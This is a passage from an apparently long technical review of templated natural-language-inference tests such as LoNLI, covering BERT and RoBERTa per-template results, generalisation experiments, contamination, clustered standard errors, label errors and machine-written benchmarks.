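| Born "earlier" or "later than" | 93% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

RoBERTa's results on pronouns and on the order of events are real successes, because its sums are close to the maximum of 200%. BERT's sum for pronouns is about 104%, so it nearly always answered "entailment".

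The two rows on birth years are the oddest. Given the years in which two people were born, BERT nearly always answered contradiction when the hypothesis used "before" or "after", while RoBERTa nearly always answered entailment, yet their averages were similar, at 49% and 48%. When the template used "earlier than" or "later than", BERT switched to answering entailment nearly every time, but its average fell only to 47%. Tarunesh and colleagues found RoBERTa's failure surprising because it could compare numbers of coins.

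A capability score should come with the accuracy for each label, or at least with the score for each pair of opposite templates. MNLI can't provide this because it doesn't have thousands of pairs that differ only in whether the hypothesis is true.

### One template, many words

BERT also gave different answers to the same template depending on the words in its slots. One template has the form "{NAME1}, but not {NAME2}, is a {PROFESSION}", with the hypothesis "{NAME2} is a {PROFESSION}". The label is contradiction whatever the job is. Tarunesh and colleagues fixed the job and the gender of the names, generated 100 examples for each combination by changing only the names, and scored BERT on each group. These are eight of the 16 jobs:

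| Job | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0% | 1% |
| politician | 2% | 35% |
| painter | 10% | 33% |
| author | 33% | 45% |
| singer | 49% | 77% |
| teacher | 62% | 63% |
| doctor | 80% | 77% |
| professor | 92% | 83% |

Over all 16 jobs, BERT averaged about 24% with men's names and 34% with women's. The gender gap is large for politicians and singers and absent for teachers. The margin of error for 100 examples is at most 10 percentage points, so most of these differences are much too big to be due to chance.

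In another template, which pairs "Emily is poor. Nancy is poorer" with "Nancy is poorer than Emily", the adjective had a similar effect, but the gender of the names hardly mattered. With men's names, BERT scored 0% for "big", 16% for "sweet", 56% for "tall", 99% for "tiny" and 100% for "creepy".

A score on 1,000 examples generated from a template is precise only for the word list used to generate them. On the "but not" template, BERT would have got about 83% right if the list had contained only "doctor" and "professor", and about 1% if it had contained only "engineer" and "poet". A person who understands "but not" doesn't need to know which job is named. BERT's average on this template is therefore better read as a sign that it had not learned the construction than as a measure of how much it had learned.

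BERT scored between 20% and 80% on 58 templates, about twice as many as RoBERTa. Tarunesh and colleagues attribute these middling scores to sensitivity to word choice. RoBERTa was both more accurate and more consistent than BERT, but average scores don't show the difference in consistency.

### Whether one capability teaches another

The templates also let researchers test whether a model that learns some kinds of reasoning can also do the others. Tarunesh and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 of the 17 capabilities and tested it on the one left out, then repeated this for each capability. As a control, they trained it on all 17.

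RoBERTa scored close to 99% on the capabilities it had trained on, but on the one it had not seen it averaged 70.5% if it had already trained on MNLI and 64.8% if it had not. Both versions got 57% when the missing capability was boolean reasoning, which is barely better than guessing between entailment and contradiction. Accuracy also fell sharply when the missing capability was comparative, conditional, coreference, implicature, quantifier, spatial or temporal reasoning.

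The 70.5% is about the same as RoBERTa's average before it had seen any templates. The 17 scores in the profile above average about 71% if each capability counts equally. So training on hundreds of thousands of examples of the other 16 capabilities seems to have given RoBERTa, on average, no improvement on the seventeenth. The comparison is rough, because the profile comes from the smaller suite, and the average hides a standard deviation of about 21 points between capabilities.

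Tarunesh and colleagues conclude that most capabilities need some reasoning or information that the others do not supply. If so, the 17 scores don't all measure the same thing, which would support analysing models by capability. But the models may instead have learned to recognise particular templates, in which case they would do badly on any template they hadn't seen, whether or not it required a new skill. To tell the two explanations apart, the experiment would have to leave out some templates within a capability, as well as whole capabilities.

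A companion experiment gives some evidence that models can improve on these tests without learning the reasoning being tested. Tarunesh and colleagues fine-tuned the MNLI-trained RoBERTa on a single capability and tested it on the others. Training on an unrelated capability raised numerical scores by an average of 13 points and spatial scores by 10, though the gains varied widely. The other templates contain hardly any information about arithmetic or directions, so the researchers suspect that the model picked up unintended patterns. It may, for instance, have learned which labels are common in the suite.

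Further training on other datasets could also lower accuracy. When Tarunesh and colleagues took a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and trained it further on CLCD, a synthetic collection of logic problems, its numerical accuracy fell by 28 points and its temporal accuracy by 30. Further training on Adversarial NLI alone lowered all eight of the capabilities they reported, by 6 to 25 points. The RoBERTa in the first table, which was trained on a larger mixture that included Adversarial NLI, did slightly better than the original. The order and mixture of training data probably account for much of these losses, since a network often loses earlier skills when it trains only on something new. A developer who used a capability profile to choose extra training data would need to rerun the whole profile afterwards, not just the tests for the weak capability.

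### Predicting what a model will do

A good capability profile should let a reader predict how the model will do on new examples. Tarunesh and colleagues tested this in pilot studies for their 2021 paper, with poor results. They gave four computer science undergraduates information about BERT's scores and asked them to predict which of five accuracy bands BERT would fall into on each of 25 unseen templates. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

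The students' favourite choice was right 24% of the time on average when they had only BERT's accuracy for each inference label, 26% when they had its accuracy on all the other templates, and 23% when they had 30 related templates and short descriptions. Four students is a very small sample, but there is no sign that the scores helped. The students found the tables of scores tiring to use, and because BERT was sensitive to particular words, its accuracy on one template was a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

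For the main study, Tarunesh and colleagues showed people examples instead of scores. They recruited ten participants in the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in solving puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Each predicted the model's answers to 125 sentence pairs, five from each of 25 templates. Beside each set of five, they saw five similar pairs with the model's actual answers, where software had highlighted the words that seemed to influence each answer most.

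When the similar pairs came from MNLI, participants correctly predicted an average of 58.7 of BERT's 125 answers, compared with about 42 expected from random guessing. When the pairs came from the templated suite, the average was 61.4, a gain well within the variation between participants. Several said they had often guessed at random when working from MNLI, whose sentences are long and mix several kinds of reasoning.

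The participants agreed with each other on about 75 to 80 of the 125 answers, more than they agreed with BERT. They had formed similar expectations, which BERT did not meet.

Participants working from templated examples predicted RoBERTa's behaviour with 12.5% higher accuracy than BERT's, and most found RoBERTa easier to predict. Tarunesh and colleagues take this as a sign that RoBERTa is more predictable, which fits its smaller number of middling templates. But participants may also have done better because they had already practised on BERT. RoBERTa was right more often too, so anyone who worked out the correct label and assumed that the model would give it would have predicted RoBERTa more accurately.

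### Language models on SNLI, MNLI and Adversarial NLI

Developers of large language models rarely publish NLI scores, so there is little evidence about recent systems. In the most thorough test, from late 2024, Madaan and colleagues ran three sizes of Llama 3.1 and three Mistral models, all before the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They put a few solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. With no examples, the models did poorly on almost every dataset. A single example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples.

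The best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the datasets, but none got above 70% on the third round of Adversarial NLI. Madaan and colleagues found no sign that seeing test items during training had raised the scores.

They also found that the remaining errors were concentrated on items that people disagree about. They tested the models on SNLI and MNLI items labeled by 100 people each. Replacing the original MNLI labels with the majority's choice changed 32% of them and raised the largest Llama model's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%. On items where nearly everyone gave the same answer, the large models were often almost perfect.

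Aluguvelly (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, on the SNLI and MNLI validation pairs in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 87.9% on SNLI and 82.6% on MNLI. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each dataset, scored 93.1% and 90.6%. These higher scores don't show that RoBERTa reasons better, because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs from the same workers and could learn their habits, whereas GPT-4o-mini had only a short instruction.

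Aluguvelly then reworded the pairs in ways meant to leave the answers unchanged, which is in effect an invariance test. Adding slang such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the hypothesis lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI by 3.4 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 1.6. Replacing words with emoji lowered their accuracy by 8.0 and 4.9 points. Some of the emoji loss may come from ambiguity rather than model error, since one emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy".

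None of the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 seems to have a published score on Adversarial NLI, and the 70% ceiling from 2024 doesn't show how well they would do. The NLI evidence for a broader claim by the linguist Shalom Lappin also comes from older models. He argues in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) that language models do well on NLI data like their training data and quickly get worse on other data, so they must rely on pattern recognition. The NLI studies he cites tested BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Mistral. Their evidence is not very strong even for older models, since in the most recent study, on sentences from scientific papers, RoBERTa lost only about 2 points when it was tested on a different branch of computer science.

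### Language models on templated tests

Nobody appears to have published a run of LoNLI on a current language model, though testing ten examples from each template would take only 3,630 short prompts. Researchers have mostly moved on to new templated tests with harder or less familiar questions. A current model would probably get most of the suite right, including the templates with "respectively" and "not", and make mistakes mainly where the label depends on how the sentences are interpreted, but this is a guess.

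Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, made templates from the comparatives section of JSeM, a Japanese counterpart to FraCaS, and used them to generate 4,304 problems. They tested GPT-4o and several open models with nine prompts. GPT-4o did best overall, and every model's accuracy varied with the prompt. The models often accepted invalid inferences such as "Taro is heavier than Hanako, so Taro is heavy", a mistake that a rule based on shared words would also make.

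GPT-4o did badly on the Japanese comparative *izyoo-ni*, which has no direct English equivalent. "Taro is heavier than Hanako" in this form presupposes that Hanako is heavy too. Even with a solved example from the same template in the prompt, GPT-4o got only 4.9% of these problems right. Random guessing among three labels would get about a third right, so GPT-4o must have been consistently giving the same wrong answer, perhaps because it treated the sentence like its English translation. When Mikami and colleagues also showed it a worked translation into logical notation and had it write its own, its accuracy rose to 23%. An average over all comparatives would have ranked GPT-4o as the strongest model and hidden this failure.

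The fixed guess also turned up in language models. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models, the newest from 2024, on inferences from general statements that allow exceptions. "Birds fly" supports the conclusion that Tweety the bird flies, but a person should drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The researchers wrote 20 examples for each pattern, and matching examples about invented things such as "zarpies" to check that the models weren't relying on prior knowledge. On 15 uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus got 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

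They then changed the question for eight of the patterns. These are the averages over the 28 models for the simplest one:

| Statement | Question | Right answer | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats are cute" | Can we reasonably infer that Chuck the cat is cute? | yes | 80.5% |
| "Cats are cute" | Does it follow deductively? | no | 25.1% |
| "All cats are cute" | Does it follow deductively? | yes | 74.8% |

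The last two rows differ only in the word "all" and have opposite answers. Their accuracies add up to 99.9%, as expected if "all" had no effect on the models' answers. For two similar patterns, the sums are about 99% and 104%. The models that did best on the ordinary version of the question also tended to do worst at rejecting the deductive one. A high score on default reasoning could therefore come from a tendency to answer yes, which the controls with opposite answers revealed. Some human readers might also take "cats are cute" to mean all cats, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken compared the models' answers with the judgements of experts, not ordinary speakers.

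Asking models to reason step by step, which usually helps, lowered the better models' scores by 11 points on average, often because they began treating "birds fly" as "all birds fly". Google's Gemma 2 27B lost 18 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost less than one, and the later of two GPT-4o versions gained 5.

Newer tests go beyond pairs of sentences and let the evaluator adjust the difficulty. *CogniLoad* (2025) generates logic puzzles of any length. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 97% of them at length 20, 87% at 50, 56% at 100 and 27% at 250. If every unit of length carried the same risk of error, 97% at length 20 would imply about 68% at length 250, so the risk per unit rose as the puzzles got longer. A fixed set of easy templates would not have shown this decline.

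*ArgGYM* (2026) generates problems about arguments that further information can defeat, and a program checks the answers. Recent models' scores vary widely across its tasks. At a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 78% on "Defence", about 52% on "Counter", and only about 10% on "Counter+S", a variant of "Counter". At the same setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 70% on "Counter" and about 30% on "Counter+S".

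## What templated tests can get wrong

RoBERTa can learn to pass LoNLI from a small sample of its examples. Tarunesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on part of the suite and tested it on other examples. Without earlier NLI training, it scored very low after seeing 1% of the data but close to 100% after seeing 2%, or about 20 examples per template. After training on MNLI, it needed only 1% to reach 100% on every capability except implicature, numerical, quantifier and taxonomic reasoning. A few hundred short sentences per capability are unlikely to teach a network about time or quantity in general, so RoBERTa had probably learned which answer goes with which sentence pattern.

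### Learning the pattern instead of the reasoning

RoBERTa gained 10 points on spatial templates after training on unrelated capabilities, and the suite's labels may explain much of that gain. In the earlier version of the suite, RoBERTa got almost nothing right on two of the eight spatial templates, those about turning round, presumably because it answered neutral. Training on almost any other capability would teach it that neutral is rare in the suite. If it then guessed between entailment and contradiction, it would get half of these pairs right, and its spatial score would rise by about 12 points even if it understood direction no better.

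In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that other generated tests are just as easy to learn. A semantic fragment is a small set of sentences that a program generates from logical rules. Six of their eight fragments test basic logic, such as negation, counting and conditionals. The other two test monotonicity, or whether a sentence stays true when a broader or narrower word replaces another. If all dogs danced, then all poodles danced, but not necessarily all mammals. BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI, averaged 47.3% on the logic fragments and 62.8% on monotonicity. After at most 3,000 further examples per fragment, it averaged 98.0% and 97.8%, and it lost only 1.3 points on MNLI.

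The logic test sentences used people and places absent from the training sentences, so BERT hadn't simply memorised names, but it could still have memorised sentence forms. Richardson and colleagues leave open how far such training generalises, though one of their results suggests it doesn't generalise far. Models trained only on the fragments scored below chance on ordinary NLI benchmarks, and even on a hand-written test designed around many of the same logical phenomena.

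The hypothesis alone also partly predicted the label in the fragments. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 49.3% on the logic fragments, where always giving the most common label scores 34.6%. On monotonicity it scored 56.7%, slightly more than fastText's 53.9% on MNLI. Richardson and colleagues reasonably took the low baseline scores as a sign that the fragments are not trivial, but generating sentences from rules doesn't by itself prevent shortcuts.

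Nobody seems to have held back some of the templates within a LoNLI capability to see whether a model learns more than the patterns, but Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, did something very similar with the CheckList suites for three other tasks. They trained BERT on a mixture of ordinary data and tests from the suite, and left out either one behaviour at a time (such as recognising that names of different places make two questions different) or a whole capability. They report each pass rate combined with the model's accuracy on ordinary data. Separating the two gives these approximate pass rates:

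| Task | No suite training | Behaviours in training | Behaviour left out | Capability left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61% | 97% | 91% | 71% |
| Duplicate questions | 63% | 96% | 68% | 60% |
| Reading comprehension | 56% | 98% | 54% | 52% |

For sentiment, most of the improvement carried over to behaviours that BERT had not trained on. For duplicate questions, very little carried over, and for reading comprehension, BERT did slightly worse than before. An evaluator who randomly split the suite's examples into training and test sets would have seen only the scores of 96% to 98%.

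Training BERT on the suite alone, after its ordinary training, did more damage. Its score on SQuAD, a standard reading comprehension dataset, fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, although it passed about nine in ten of the templated tests.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, separated the two kinds of learning for NLI itself. They generated sentence pairs for two inferences. One rewords "I baked him a cake" as "I baked a cake for him", and the other compares quantities, so that a marriage of more than 7 years entails one of more than 2. They made the training and test sentences differ in complexity, vocabulary or the size of the numbers. BERT learned to compare numbers in the range it had trained on but did badly on other ranges. It handled the rewording in complicated sentences only after training on a fairly wide variety of them.

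These results do not count against a suite used only for testing. Tarunesh and colleagues say that such a suite needs no training split and that providing one might be a bad idea. But LoNLI's examples, templates and generating program are all public, so an evaluator can't be sure that a recent model hasn't trained on them.

### Training data built like the test

Searches for contamination usually look for copies of test items, which remain a serious problem. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some base models, which have had no fine-tuning, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for those items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. Evaluators using a templated suite can easily guard against recitation by generating new items with different names and numbers,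 but this doesn't help against a model that has learned the templates.

A model can also gain from training data that contain no test items but come from the same procedure. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, studied a benchmark in which a model must find, among about 117,000 documents, the one that states the same mathematics problem as a given text. A language model wrote the correct documents from a fixed prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained two copies of a small search model on the same number of examples. One copy's examples came from the benchmark's own prompt, run through another company's language model. For the other copy, a computer algebra program made the examples and checked that they were right. The table shows how often each copy ranked the right document first, on the benchmark's easy tier and on real exam problems printed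 in two languages:

| | No extra training | Algebra-checked examples | Benchmark's own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, easy tier | 8.3% | 17.1% | 62.4% |
| Real problems in two languages | 84.7% | 56.5% | 66.3% |

Using the benchmark's prompt added 45 points on the benchmark and about 10 on the real problems, where both trained copies of the model did worse than the original. Leaked test items explained only about one of the 45 points, so searching for copied items would have missed nearly all of the effect. Examples that a language model had rewritten under unrelated prompts recovered between half and two thirds of the gap, which suggests that much of it came from learning what machine-written paraphrases look like.

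This doesn't happen with every synthetic benchmark. On a second one, a model trained on imitations of the test data also got better at finding real duplicates, so it had mostly learned the task. On a third, the planned attack failed. But a suite of templates is unusually vulnerable because the rules for generating it are short and public. Even someone who adds generated logic problems to a model's training data for good reasons may raise its LoNLI score much more than they improve its reasoning.

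### Counting templates instead of examples

Because a model tends to pass or fail a template as a whole, LoNLI's 363,000 examples make its scores look far more precise than they are. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of examples in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the total number of examples, n, by the design effect gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative:

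effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to repeated judgments by one language model.

Let r be the correlation between a model's results on examples from the same template. If r is 0, every example counts in full, and if r is 1, each template counts as a single example. Suppose a capability has ten templates with 1,000 examples each, and r is 0.5. The 10,000 examples then give about as much information as 10,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5), or about 20, independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 18 points, whereas a formula that treats all the examples as independent would put it below one.

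Generating more examples from the same templates hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed the number of templates divided by r. Writing more templates does help, as these effective numbers show:

| r | 10 templates, 10 examples each | 10 templates, 1,000 each | 100 templates, 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 | 99 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 182 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 11 | 110 |

In practice r seems to be high. Tarunesh and colleagues list RoBERTa's accuracy on six temporal templates in the earlier version of the suite: 96%, 0%, 100%, 0%, 89% and 96%. Dividing the variance of these accuracies by p(1 − p), where p is their average, gives an r of about 0.87. They chose these templates because the results were interesting, so r may be lower across the whole suite. The earlier version had only two conditional templates. Even if r is 0.5, its 2,000 conditional examples give about as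 much information as four independent examples, so we can learn very little from RoBERTa's 30-point lead over BERT on conditionals.

An evaluator doesn't need to guess r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which takes the correlation from the results themselves:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on example i (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different examples in the same group. When examples in the same group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the estimated standard error grows. With only a handful of groups, the estimate is unreliable and usually too small.

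Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that correcting for grouped questions matters on ordinary benchmarks too. DROP, a reading test that asks about quantities, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so its questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. He suggests reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. For LoNLI, that would mean reporting 363 groups alongside 363,000 examples.

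Comparisons between models are less affected, because both models are tested on the same templates. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

Whether to use the narrow margins or the corrected ones depends on what the score is meant to show. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) treats clustering as a question of study design, and in surveys the adjustment is for groups drawn from a larger population. Someone who only wants to know how RoBERTa does on LoNLI's own templates can therefore use the narrow margins. But a capability score is normally a claim about, say, temporal reasoning in general, so the templates have to represent many others that nobody wrote. Even the corrected margin is then probably too narrow,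 because it assumes the templates are a random sample, and a single researcher thought of all 363.

### Wrong labels by the thousand

A mistake in a template spoils every example made from it, whereas a careless crowd worker spoils only a few pairs. LoNLI's table of representative examples seems to contain such a mistake. The premise is "Martin is the child of Susan. Jill is the child of Susan." and the hypothesis is that Susan has at least 2 children. The printed label is contradiction, although the premise entails the hypothesis.

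According to the table, the annotators agreed unanimously on contradiction. That is hard to believe of two careful readers, so it may only be a misprint. The earlier paper has a similar template in which the hypothesis mentions fewer children than the premise names, such as one child instead of several. Most people would call that a contradiction. If somebody later added "at least" to this template and kept its label, 1,000 examples are mislabeled.

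Luz de Araujo and Roth found a clearer case in CheckList's suite for duplicate questions. One test, named for the fact that order matters, labeled "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates. A model that understood the difference between these questions would have failed the test. Luz de Araujo and Roth changed the label before using the suite.

Other labels are only slightly wrong. In LoNLI, "Evelyn is weaker than Billy but not Michael" is labeled as entailing that Evelyn is stronger than Michael. The two annotators agreed on this label, but Evelyn and Michael could be equally strong. A model that accounts for this will answer neutral and be marked wrong.

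One wrong template lowers a perfect model's score by about 5 points on a capability with 21 templates, LoNLI's average, and by 33 points on a capability with three. LoNLI's check of five examples per template should catch a template that is always wrong, but it is much less likely to catch one that is wrong only with certain words. If 10% of a template's examples have the wrong label, five random examples will all have correct labels 59% of the time. With twenty examples, that falls to 12%. However, a researcher can repair a bad template by changing one line and running the program again, whereas SNLI's wrong labels have to be found one pair at a time.

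LoNLI's shortage of neutral examples also looks fixable, at least for some capabilities. Richardson and colleagues' program produces neutral pairs by making a substitution in the wrong direction, as with the dogs and the mammals. Rozen and colleagues' number templates produce six neutral hypotheses, four entailments and twelve contradictions for each premise. For example, a marriage that lasted "more than 7 years" may or may not have lasted 8. But with these proportions, a model that always answers contradiction would score 55%.

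### One text with two labels

Some of LoNLI's labels are meant to conflict, as with the step from "some" of the balls to "all" of them. The pair about the silverware and the plate also appears twice, with the claim that Barbara asked for both labeled a contradiction in one template and neutral in another, which Tarunesh and colleagues classify as boolean reasoning. Because the texts are identical, a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can average at most 50% over each pair of templates.

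These conflicts can lower a model's scores even when it makes no mistake in reasoning, and which scores fall depends on how the model reads the sentences. On the earlier version, a model that read every sentence in the strict logical way would lose two of the 19 implicature templates, or about 11 points. A model that read them as people do in conversation would lose one of 12 quantifier templates (8 points) and one of 27 boolean ones (4 points).

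Tarunesh and colleagues wanted the paired templates to show which reading a model adopts, and they say a model should stick to one reading when the context doesn't show which is intended. This is reasonable to measure, but it shouldn't count towards accuracy. An evaluator could report the share of answers that follow each reading, or state the intended reading in the prompt and score the answers as usual.

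### Short sentences and false premises

Templates can produce sentences that contradict real-world facts, and this can affect a model's answers. In one LoNLI premise, San Diego is 82 miles from Sacramento and 27 miles from Boston. The hypothesis, that San Diego is nearer to Sacramento than to Boston, is labeled a contradiction. The label is correct because NLI takes the premise as true, but the hypothesis is true in reality. A model that gets this pair wrong may be unable to compare the numbers or to connect fewer miles with "nearer", but it may also be relying on real geography from its training data. Invented town names would rule out the last explanation.

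Natural text also has longer sentences, in which the relevant words are harder to find. Rozen and colleagues reduced this difference by starting from real MNLI premises, such as "Even our noble Saudi allies aren't willing to lend us their air bases". They kept the word that matters, "lend", and turned at least four other parts of the sentence into slots. Crowd workers wrote six fillings for each slot, each of which had to make sense with the rest of the sentence. At the rates they were paid, this cost about $7.50 a template, or roughly $435 for all 58. The resulting sentences vary much more than those made from lists of names and jobs, and they read more like ordinary prose.

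BERT has trouble carrying a skill from simple sentences to complicated ones, which suggests that high scores on short templates are weak evidence of how a model will do on real documents. Low scores are stronger evidence. A model that can't work out who is from Canada in a ten-word sentence probably can't do it in a contract either, unless it failed only because the short sentence was strange.

### Who chooses the capabilities

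The list of capabilities also affects what a profile shows. On the earlier version, RoBERTa got 99% on presupposition and 35% on implicature. A single score for the whole pragmatic group would have been 65%, which would have hidden nearly the largest contrast in the profile. Some capability that Tarunesh and colleagues did not divide may well contain a similar contrast.

The same category name can also cover different material in different versions of a test. World knowledge in LoNLI means geography, but in the earlier version it also included Nobel prize winners, the effect of brakes on speed, and popularity on social media. Each template in the earlier version's knowledge group had 100 examples, while all other templates had 1,000, so the knowledge templates counted for much less in the overall average.

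A suite can leave gaps even within a single capability. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that CheckList's sentiment suite checks whether changing a person's name alters the prediction but has no such test for the names of organisations. Reading a sample of natural pairs and noting which ones resemble no template would be an easy way to find such gaps.

### Tests written by language models

Tests written by a language model may be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests that people had written with care, DROP and CondaQA, the second of which asks about the implications of negated statements. They had to rewrite the prompts several times to get usable questions. One of the researchers then judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid. When 16 language-processing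 researchers compared machine-written and human-written material, they often preferred the machine's, perhaps because it was simpler and followed the guidelines more literally.

Gill and colleagues then ran five models on both versions, using only valid questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. The CondaQA figures are accuracies, and the DROP figures measure how far the model's answer overlaps with the right one:

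| Model | CondaQA, people | CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo | DROP, people | DROP, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every score was higher on the machine-written version. The models kept the same order on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last to first. Some of that change may be chance, because the five scores on the human-written CondaQA questions are consistent with a set of 116 questions, which would give each score a margin of error of about 8 points. GPT-4 Turbo, which generated the machine-written questions, did not gain more than the other models.

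Other work is more encouraging about rankings. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), language models write tests of code security. The tested models ranked in nearly the same order on forty scenarios built with an entirely different set of models (rank correlation above 0.9), and the models that had helped write the tests had no systematic advantage. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library-catalogue tasks with entirely machine-written texts, cites evidence that tests based on real documents can reproduce the rankings of human-curated tests. It also warns that search models tend to rank machine-written text above equivalent human text, which could affect its own results.

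A stable ranking of models is not enough for capability-wise analysis, though, which compares one model's scores on different skills. Llama 3.3 scored about 30 points higher on negation than on quantities in the human-written tests, but only about 7 points higher in the machine-written ones. The two scales differ slightly, but that can't explain the change. A developer who would start work on arithmetic after seeing the human-written results would have much less reason to after seeing the machine-written ones.
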